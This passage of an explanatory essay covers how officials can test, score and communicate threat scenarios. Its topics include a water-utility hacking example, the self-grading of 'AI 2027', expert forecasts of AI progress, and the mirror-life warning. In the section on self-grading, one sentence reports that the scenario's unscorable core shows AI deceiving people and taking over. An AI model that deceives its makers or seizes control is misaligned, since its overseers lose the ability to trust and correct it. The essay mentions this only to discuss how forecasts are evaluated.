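Hackers caused none of the twelve outages. If they had caused such outages at 0.375% of companies a year, the chance of seeing none in 800 company-years would be only about 5%. So the true rate was probably lower, at least in the past.

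The probability training that worked in the tournament taught people to look up similar events, but the 45-minute session also covered other things, so we don't know how much looking up similar events contributed. Decision makers also have good reason not to rely on expert opinion alone. Wright and Goodwin cite Tetlock's study of about 28,000 predictions by some 280 experts, who usually did no better than simple statistical models.

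Even so, Wright and Goodwin warn against letting past cases limit a prediction. The directors should therefore use 4.4% as a starting point and ask what the records leave out.

### 3. Split the story into conditional steps

Now the directors read the story and estimate each part, assuming that the earlier parts have happened:

- Hackers get into the supplier's software before 2030: 20%.
- They use it to stop this city's pumps: 10%.
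- Staff fail to restart the pumps by hand within a day: 30%.
- At least 100,000 people then go without water for three days: 50%.

The chance of the whole story is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.003, or 0.3%.

Scenario training that included decision trees improved forecasts, but nobody tested the trees separately, so the evidence for them is indirect. Splitting a story into steps can also make it more convincing, as seems to have happened with the specialists in Tetlock's exercises. The directors can check for this by also estimating the chance that each step won't happen. If they put the chance of a failed restart at 30%, they should put the chance of a successful one at 70%.

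A critic can misuse this method by adding steps. Someone who never gives a step a probability above 90% will give a ten-step scenario a probability of no more than 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%, even if every step is almost certain.

### 4. List other routes, and reasons it may not happen

In *Multiple Explanation* (1995), Edward Hirt and Keith Markman asked people to explain either one or two possible outcomes of an event, then judge how likely the outcomes were. Explaining one outcome tends to make it seem more likely. Explaining a second outcome reduced this bias only if people found the second outcome plausible, but it didn't have to be the opposite of the first. Adding an alternative scenario that nobody believes is therefore unlikely to help.

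More alternatives aren't always better. Lawrence Sanna and colleagues reported in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002) that people asked to list ten ways a historical event could have turned out differently found this hard and became more convinced that the real outcome had been inevitable. Listing only two did not have this effect. The study was about past events, but it suggests that the directors should look for a few good alternatives rather than a long list.

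People are bad at noticing what is missing from a list of causes. Wright and Goodwin suggest asking a group to imagine that the event has already happened and explain how, because this produced more causes in an experiment published in 1989. The exercise is part of their proposal to build scenarios backwards, in which planners start with what they want to protect, name the worst result they can imagine, and make it worse until they can no longer believe it. They then write down why. In Wright and Goodwin's example, a London taxi company realises that underground trains are unlikely to get much faster soon, but could get much slower if police start searching bags after a terrorist attack.

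The usual forward method can miss such possibilities because it follows only a few chains of events from the present. It may also give too narrow a range, such as economic growth between −1% and 4%, without showing that growth must fall inside it. Wright and Goodwin don't report testing whether their own method leads to better decisions.

The directors imagine that the taps ran dry in August 2028. They think of burst pipes, floods and power cuts, which the base rate already includes. They also think of hackers who steal an employee's password instead of attacking the supplier, and give such routes a combined chance of 1%. Looking for reasons why the story might fail, they discover that some of the city's pumps are too old for a computer to control. These could supply many of the residents, so they lower the last step from 50% to 25%, and the story falls to 0.15%. If the routes are independent,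 the chance of an outage from any cause is

1 − (0.956 × 0.9985 × 0.99) ≈ 5.5%.

### 5. Ask people who did not write the story

People tend to build scenarios from beliefs they already hold, and the scenarios can then strengthen those beliefs. Scenario planners sometimes invite outsiders with unusual views to counter this, but Wright and Goodwin describe such contributions as "unstructured and unevaluated". Researchers have studied devil's advocates more thoroughly, but they have mostly asked whether people valued the process, not whether it improved their forecasts.

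Wright and Goodwin suggest giving reviewers a fixed list of questions, such as what the scenario leaves out and whether a competitor would see the problem differently. They also recommend examining the motives of everyone involved. In one study they cite, students who acted out the roles in six conflicts predicted the outcomes accurately. Someone at the water company could play the hackers and explain why they would target a city with little money to pay a ransom.

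The evidence for combining several people's estimates is better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts in a 2022 tournament about threats to humanity. The institute, whose chief scientist is Tetlock, brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters for the tournament. Teams also did well in the earlier tournament, so reviewers could write down their own estimates first, then discuss and revise them.

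Outside review can raise the estimated probability of a frightening story as well as lower it. Suppose the directors ask three engineers from another city to review the steps. The engineers' own staff once failed to restart pumps by hand in a drill, and the engineers put the chance of failure at 50%, 60% and 70%. Using the median of 60% doubles the story's probability to 0.3% and raises the total to 5.6%.

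### 6. Name indicators and dates

Tetlock found that experts were good at explaining away wrong forecasts. They would insist that the event had almost happened, or that only their timing was off. These excuses are harder to make if the forecaster has named an observable event and a deadline.

The directors choose two indicators. One is a report, by the end of 2027, that hackers have reached the supplier's customers through its software. The first step would then be certain, and the probability of the story would rise to 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 1.5%, five times the current figure. The other is how quickly staff restart the pumps in a drill in March 2027. If they restart them quickly, the directors will lower the chance of failure from 60% to 10%, and the probability of the story will fall to 0.05%.

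Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend similar triggers for AI in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Governments would revise their plans if, for example, AI systems could complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or had automated more than half of AI research. The researchers don't test whether governments with such triggers make better decisions.

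If a scenario's author leaves out a test, outsiders can add one. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates this prediction precisely enough to be proved wrong and gives it about a 6% chance of coming true.

### 7. Score the result

In January 2030, the directors score their forecast of 5.6%. The Brier score is 2 × 0.056² ≈ 0.006 if there was no outage and 2 × 0.944² ≈ 1.78 if there was one. A single score doesn't show whether 5.6% was a good estimate, so they should also score their forecasts about the indicators and every other scenario they considered.

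For rare dangers, even this may not be enough. Suppose one adviser gives each of 20 independent dangers a 1% chance and another gives each a 3% chance. The chance that none of them happens is 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% if the first adviser is right and 0.97²⁰ ≈ 54% if the second is. Although the second adviser's estimates are three times as high, seeing none of the dangers happen would barely help us choose between the two.

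We also can't assume that people who forecast the near future well are better at judging distant disasters. When the Forecasting Research Institute analyzed its 2022 tournament, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasters' accuracy on those questions was almost unrelated to their views about long-term risks to humanity.

#### How the authors graded "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* contains enough figures and dates to be scored. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which compares the predictions for 2025 with what happened. The comparison covers test scores, the length of coding tasks that AI could complete, companies' revenue and market value, computing power, and how much AI was speeding up AI research.

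Some of the predictions in *AI 2027* did well, such as its prediction that OpenAI's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion, when the real figure was about $20 billion. Others did badly. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on a software repair test would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. Overall, the authors judged that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, and they thought most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

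They used this figure to adjust the dates. The story came out 21 months before the start of 2027, and at 65% of the pace the same progress would take 21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months. The rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the story, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff.

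In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of actual progress to roughly 70–90% of the story's pace. It also judged the section on mid-2026 "more of a miss", because China had not merged its AI projects as the story predicted.

#### What self-grading cannot show

The grade depends heavily on the authors' choices. In February, averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%. The authors averaged the categories instead, which gave a lower figure, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. They also found that coding ability had advanced at 66% of the pace in a graph they had published, but at 104% of the pace in a corrected version.

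By August, they had removed some older predictions, including the test scores for mid-2025, one of which had been far too high, so we can't use the rise from 65% to measure how much AI progress sped up. They were open about these changes and sometimes chose the less flattering figure, but no independent reviewer decided which predictions to count.

It would help to have someone with no stake in the result grade the scenario's predictions, especially someone who sets the grading rules early. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), written by an outsider, grades Aschenbrenner's essays this way. It rates three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade, and lists the evidence that would change each verdict.

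No grader could yet score the most important parts of *AI 2027*, in which AI deceives people and takes over. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out in a comment that revenue is easy to measure, but it is hard to tell whether an AI system shares its makers' aims. Early success also gives only limited support to the later parts. If each step in the first section's eight-step story is 80% likely, the chance of the ending rises from 17% to 33% once the first three steps come true.

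### When base rates and expert medians mislead

In a field that changes quickly, these checks could make officials confident in a wrong conclusion. A base rate gives equal weight to years when a danger hardly existed and years when it was growing fast, and experts may have formed their expectations during the slow years. Officials who trust both the base rate and the experts may dismiss the people who noticed the change first, and by the time the records look alarming, it may be too late to prepare.

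There is good evidence that this has happened with AI. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts to predict the best AI score on a test of hard programming problems. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, an OpenAI model scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" AI progress.

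The 2022 tournament had a similar result. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level that month. Median expert forecasts can also change quickly. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey taken the year before.

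The programming result is weaker than it looks. A reader of the institute's article noted that the score came from five correct answers to 15 problems. Earlier models had solved three between them, though no single model had solved more than one. Forecasters also sometimes overestimate technology. In the 2022 tournament, specialists expected machines to be removing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Raising that forecast on the assumption that experts are always too cautious would have made it worse.

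A better response is to use the recent rate of change as the base rate. In the 2022 tournament, extending the current trend beat the individual forecasters, and their median forecast did not clearly outperform it. But many of the questions were about things that change slowly, and a trend can stop.

Comparing a forecast with a trend can at least show where the forecast needs explaining. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of the longest software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The median expert expected this length to grow from 1.5 hours at the time of the survey to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but gave only a 50% chance of it reaching eight hours by 2030. If growth continued at the rate expected for 2026, it would pass eight hours during 2027. The experts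 may have good reasons to expect a slowdown, and an official should ask what those reasons are.

### How to avoid dismissing a true alarm

The water company's records come from years when skilled hackers were scarce, and AI may be changing that. So the directors repeat the calculation with more capable attackers. They raise the chance of a break-in at the supplier from 20% to 60% and the chance that hackers then stop the pumps from 10% to 30%. This makes the story nine times as likely, at 2.7%. If the other hacking routes also become nine times as likely, the chance of an outage is

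1 − (0.956 × 0.973 × 0.91) ≈ 15%.

The directors don't have to agree on whether 5.6% or 15% is right if both figures lead to the same decision. A contract for emergency water tankers costs $200,000 for the three years and would prevent $5 million of harm in an outage, so it is worth buying if the chance of an outage is above 4%, as it is with either figure. A director who considered only the story's probability of 0.3% would have turned the contract down.

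The median expert forecast can obscure the views of people who take a danger much more seriously. On the programming test, the top quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, while the median expert expected 33%. Before rejecting a scenario, officials should find the highest estimate from someone with a good record, learn the reasons for it, and see whether accepting it would change the decision. They can also ask one reviewer to argue that the scenario is too mild.

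Wright and Goodwin discuss "predictable surprises", disasters that leaders had enough information to expect but did little to prevent, because the cost was immediate and the benefit was vague. They doubt that airlines would have paid for armoured cockpit doors before September 2001. People who would have to pay for a precaution may find a low probability convenient, so they shouldn't be the only ones to estimate the danger.

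Officials should also record which scenarios they reject, why they rejected them, and when they will review them. Sarma and colleagues warn that yearly reviews would be too slow if AI advances as quickly as some forecasters expect. A short review every three months would be enough for the water company to notice if hackers had stopped another city's pumps.

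## How can officials act on a threat and speak about it without adding to the harm?

An official who has tested a scenario and still wants to act on it can limit the damage if the scenario turns out to be wrong. She can buy things that would also help in other emergencies, set the programme to end on a fixed date unless someone renews it, and ask people with no stake in the programme to judge it.

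### Preparing for many dangers at once

On 15 April 2013, two bombs exploded near the finish line of the Boston Marathon. Three people died at the scene and more than 260 were injured, but everyone who reached a hospital alive survived. For years, Boston's hospitals and ambulance crews had rehearsed for many kinds of disaster. Most of what they practised, such as sorting patients by urgency and spreading them among hospitals, works equally well after a bomb, a fire or a train crash.

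Luck also helped. A medical tent for runners was close to the bombs, several major trauma centres were nearby, and the attack happened on a public holiday, shortly before hospital shifts changed. Nobody can say how many people would have died in a city with the same hospitals but no drills.

General preparation can also miss a need that a specific scenario would reveal. In *Tourniquet Use at the Boston Marathon Bombing* (2015), the surgeon David King and colleagues found that most people bleeding dangerously from a limb got either an improvised tourniquet at the scene or none. American soldiers had carried proper tourniquets for years because the army had planned specifically for bombs.

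The choice between a general measure and one aimed at a specific danger depends on how sure officials are about which danger is the largest. Suppose a city faces five dangers, each with an expected loss of $20 million. A general measure that prevents 10% of all the losses is worth $10 million, while a specific one that prevents 40% of the losses from one danger is worth $8 million. If that danger accounted for $60 million of the $100 million total, the specific measure would be worth $24 million. A scenario that makes one danger look larger than it is will therefore push officials towards the specific measure.

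### Ending a programme unless someone renews it

In 2006, Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security power to regulate security at chemical plants, because terrorists might blow one up or steal chemicals for a bomb. The power was due to expire after three years, which should have forced Congress to review the programme.

For several years, Congress extended the programme almost automatically in successive budget bills. In late 2011, a leaked internal memo revealed that the department had not approved a single plant's security plan, although it had spent nearly $500 million. Congress held hearings, and in 2014 it passed a law that extended the programme for four years and created a faster way to approve plans. The department cleared its backlog within a few years. The leak probably did more than the expiry date to bring about these improvements, but the need to renew the programme gave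 Congress a convenient occasion to fix it.

An expiry date can also end a programme that few people want to end. In July 2023, the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 for another extension. Senator Rand Paul, who had complained about duplicate federal programmes, blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the power lapsed. Inspectors could no longer enforce the rules at more than 3,000 plants, and the government stopped checking their workers for links to terrorism.

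A review is more likely to be useful if it is finished several months before the money runs out, and if officials write down at the start what evidence would justify renewal.

### Separating the advocates from the evaluators

Because an agency can gain from stressing a threat, someone else should judge whether the threat has faded and whether the agency's programme works.

The US armed services used to largely test their own weapons, which meant that a service could judge a weapon it was eager to buy. In the 1970s, Soviet helicopters acquired missiles that could hit American tanks from beyond the range of the army's anti-aircraft guns, so the army ordered a new gun called the Sergeant York. In 1983, Congress created a separate testing office in the Pentagon, whose director reports to the defense secretary and to Congress. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the gun after realistic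 trials in 1985 showed that it added little protection.

The government had already spent about $1.8 billion on the gun because the army had begun production before the trials. Cancelling it avoided about $3 billion in further spending, but the helicopters were still dangerous and the army had to wait longer for a defence against them.

The United States is now trying a similar separation in biology. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) requires scientists who apply for federal money to state whether their work could make a microbe more dangerous. If it could, a committee at their institution, without conflicts of interest, helps assess the risks and benefits, and an independent national board then reviews the project. The board should normally take no more than 90 days. It will publish a report every year and may audit up to a quarter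 of the applications in which scientists reported no such risk.

The policy came out in July 2026, so it has no results yet. One clear drawback is that funding for potentially dangerous research, which the government suspended in 2025, stays suspended until agencies have written their guidance and set up the board. The board's independence is also limited, because the agencies that fund the research will establish it and don't have to follow its advice.

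### Do frightening messages work?

Officials also have to decide how to talk about the danger. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. The studies compared frightening messages, mostly about health, with milder messages or none. On average, the frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ from one another), which is a fairly small effect. The typical person who saw a frightening message was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group. If the messages had no effect, that figure would be 50%.

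The messages worked better when they told people what to do about the danger and assured them that they could do it. They also worked better when people had to act only once, for example by having a medical test, than when people had to change a habit.

*Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* describes a theory that people who feel threatened but helpless will try to control their fear instead of the danger, perhaps by avoiding or rejecting the message. Tannenbaum and colleagues found only partial support for this. Frightening messages were more effective when they included advice about what to do, but they had some effect without it, and the researchers found no conditions in which they backfired on average.

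*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute in which critics, including Gerjo Kok and colleagues, argue that fear appeals make people defensive and work only in very rare cases.

Later work also gives reason to doubt that frightened people will act. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, most of them published since 2020. The messages generally improved attitudes to vaccination and intentions to get vaccinated. But only one study, on tetanus, measured whether people got the vaccine, and it found that a frightening message made no difference. One study can't settle the matter, but its result is a reason not to assume that people who intend to get vaccinated will do so.

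Health messages usually concern a risk to the reader and offer a simple remedy, while many threat scenarios describe a collapse that the reader can do nothing about. Officials can partly fix this by naming a useful step readers can take. The water company in the last section could advise residents to store three days of drinking water, which would help whether hackers or a burst pipe caused the outage.

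Officials should also expect people to hear the most alarming sentence without its context. In November 2024, British newspapers reported that the cabinet minister Pat McFadden would tell a NATO conference that President Putin was "ready to cripple Britain" with cyberattacks. But according to Chatham House, in the speech he discussed Russia's ability to cut off electricity mainly in connection with its war in Ukraine. Either he had changed his remarks or the newspapers had misrepresented them. Chatham House adds that exaggerated warnings can help Russia by making Britain look weak and Russia look strong.

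Retreating from an alarm is also hard. Rosenberg notes that leaders who have stressed a threat lose credibility if they later seem to play it down. Retreating would be easier if they said in their first announcement what evidence would make them less worried.

### What should a published scenario tell its readers?

Authors who publish a threat scenario should say whether it is fiction and how likely they think it is, or that they decline to estimate the likelihood. They should also list the few assumptions the ending depends on, and say whether they would gain or lose money if people believed the story. This would all fit in a short paragraph, though some of it probably has little effect on readers.

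Labelling a story as fiction doesn't seem to make it much less persuasive. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), Melanie Green and Timothy Brock had people read a story about a psychiatric patient who kills a young girl in a shopping mall. Readers' beliefs shifted towards those the story implied, and whether the researchers called it fact or fiction made little difference. The label is still useful because it keeps people from thinking the events happened, but it has to be hard to miss. Many of the listeners frightened by Welles's Martian play had tuned in after the opening announcement.

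Making a warning more conspicuous may help. In *When information security depends on font size*, people who saw a conspicuous, threatening computer security warning reported more fear and a stronger intention to protect themselves than people who saw a milder, less noticeable one. The differences were small, and the experiment did not involve fiction.

There is better evidence that readers use probabilities. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries to interpret sentences from reports on climate change. When the sentences contained only phrases such as "very likely", their interpretations varied widely and often differed from the intended meaning. When numbers appeared next to the phrases, their interpretations came closer to it.

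Disclosing financial interests can do harm. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, raising their average advice from about $20 to about $24. The guessers didn't discount the advice enough, and their guesses became less accurate. Readers should still know who stands to profit from a scenario, but an assessment by someone with no stake in it would help them more.

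Nobody seems to have tested whether listing a scenario's assumptions makes readers more careful. A list would at least help critics argue about the assumptions instead of the plot.

### What should a warning leave out?

The argument for limiting detail is that most readers need to know only that a disaster could happen, and explaining how to cause one could help an attacker. In December 2011, a panel that advises the US government on biosecurity asked *Science* and *Nature* to remove key details from two papers about bird flu viruses that scientists had altered to spread between ferrets. The details might have helped attackers, but they might also have helped scientists watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, and nobody had a system for giving the full papers only to people who needed them. In March 2012, after seeing revised versions and hearing more from the scientists, the panel supported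 publishing both papers, one of them by 12 votes to 6. Both appeared in full after months of delay.

Openness lets outsiders discover that a warning is wrong. Other laboratories did this when they found that an existing treatment worked against the supposedly new botulinum toxin. Openness also gives a say to the people who would bear the burden of a precaution or live with the danger. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Open Science Statement* (2025) argues that openness helps countries respond together to global threats and matters especially to poorer countries, which may have less scientific capacity.

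Defenders also need some knowledge that is dangerous to produce. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that infectious disease specialists fear the new American research restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

Officials can compromise by having outside specialists check the full version, then publishing the conclusion and recommended precautions without the instructions. Google DeepMind did something similar with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a debate in Geneva, one of the company's managers says her team consulted fifty scientists before deciding to release the results to everyone. But outside reviewers may share the author's enthusiasm, so it matters who chooses them.

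### The warning about mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins and DNA almost entirely from one form of each. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, but chemists make individual mirror molecules, and some approved medicines contain them.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that a mirror bacterium could be extraordinarily dangerous. Their paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), explains that immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against it. Many of the natural enemies that keep bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. In the worst case, it would spread through many ecosystems like an invasive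 species and kill a large share of plants and animals, including people. The scientists thought medicines and other countermeasures could protect only some of the victims.

Adamala and colleagues gave no probability for this, saying only that they could not rule it out. The Citrini memo's authors similarly could not put the chance of their crisis at zero. But Adamala and colleagues also published a 299-page technical report with their evidence, called their analysis uncertain and asked for counterarguments. The J. Craig Venter Institute, where several of them worked, says in *Risks of mirror bacteria* that it received no funding for the research.

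#### Why did they speak so early?

Adamala and colleagues thought that scientists wouldn't be able to make a mirror organism for at least a decade. They spoke early partly because they saw no safe way to keep one. Laboratories have accidents, and even if the first mirror bacterium couldn't survive outside a laboratory, someone could later make one that could.

Some scientists had also begun to work towards mirror organisms. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million in 2019 to two projects that aimed to create mirror cells. Several of the authors had once hoped to make a mirror organism themselves, and most had at first doubted that it could be very dangerous. The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn* reports that Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University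 of Minnesota, gave up her work on a mirror cell once she understood the risks. Scientists can abandon such a goal more easily before companies and careers depend on it.

Scientists would also lose fairly little by stopping. The authors saw few benefits in mirror bacteria that researchers couldn't get in other ways, and wanted most research on mirror molecules to continue.

#### Could publishing the warning make things worse?

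The *Science* article doesn't explain how its authors weighed the risk of giving someone the idea, but the idea was already public. *Opening remarks* (Smith, 2025), a presentation by one of the authors, quotes a 1992 letter in *Science* and a 2010 *WIRED* article that mentioned the same danger. So the warning revealed little about the basic threat, but it drew far more attention to it.

An invented example shows what matters most. Suppose that ten laboratories are openly trying to make a mirror bacterium. Each has a 3% chance of succeeding, and a 10% chance of letting the organism escape if it does. The expected number of releases is

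10 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.03.

Now suppose that a warning persuades nine of them to stop but attracts two hostile groups. Each of these has only a 1% chance of succeeding, but would certainly release the organism. The expected number falls slightly, to

(1 × 0.03 × 0.1) + (2 × 0.01) = 0.023.

With three hostile groups it would be 0.033, and the warning would have made things worse. There was some reason to expect very few such groups, because the project would need large investments and major technical advances, and the organism could also kill people on the attackers' own side. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* notes that technical progress could lower the cost and allow more people to try.

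Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity expert at King's College London, called the scientists' approach "a role model of responsible science today", according to ZME Science.

#### What has happened since?

Scientists at a 2025 conference on the future of biotechnology signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Britain's main research funder has only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called for international red lines well before anyone could make a mirror organism.

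The strongest official step so far is the US policy of July 2026, which bars federal money for creating mirror organisms as part of a wider ban on dangerous biological research. But The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* points out that no binding worldwide ban exists, and that many restrictions of this kind don't cover privately funded work.

#### Is the response premature?

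Some scientists think the evidence does not yet justify the alarm about mirror life. In *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026), Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, calls a working mirror bacterium an "enormous leap" from present chemistry and says nobody knows whether one could survive outside controlled conditions. Another expert in the same piece takes the threat "not at all" seriously because no one has come close to making such an organism. A speaker at a workshop held by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, said it was premature to identify measures for reducing the risk.

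Others think the response is too slow. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, told The Biologist he was disappointed that there had been no immediate moratorium.

Nobody is close to making mirror life, but that is a weak argument against refusing to fund it. Refusing now affects few people, because few want the money, and officials can reverse the decision if the danger turns out to be small. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting on laws and treaties now because they take so long. Most experts at the debate in Geneva estimated that mirror life was one to three decades away, but it may come sooner. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that a sufficiently powerful AI system could shorten the wait considerably.

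The objection is much stronger against restrictions on earlier research, some of which could lead to useful medicines. Scientists disagree on how far back the limits should reach. *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* (Evans, Callender and colleagues, 2025) calls for a more nuanced public debate about such research, and two of its five authors had signed the original warning. The Straits Times article favours closer scrutiny as research gets nearer to a mirror organism, which would be a form of staged commitment.

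So far, the people who raised the alarm have also helped to organise the discussion of it. One of the warning's authors is affiliated with the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which asked the National Academies to hold their workshop and helped pay for a meeting of more than 125 people, described in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025). The workshop included critics, and the earlier research had its own sponsors, so this doesn't show that the warning is wrong. But the experts at the workshop disagreed widely about the size of the risk, and one speaker asked for research to reduce the disagreement. Adamala and colleagues have suggested some, such as testing how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules, which would not require making a mirror organism.
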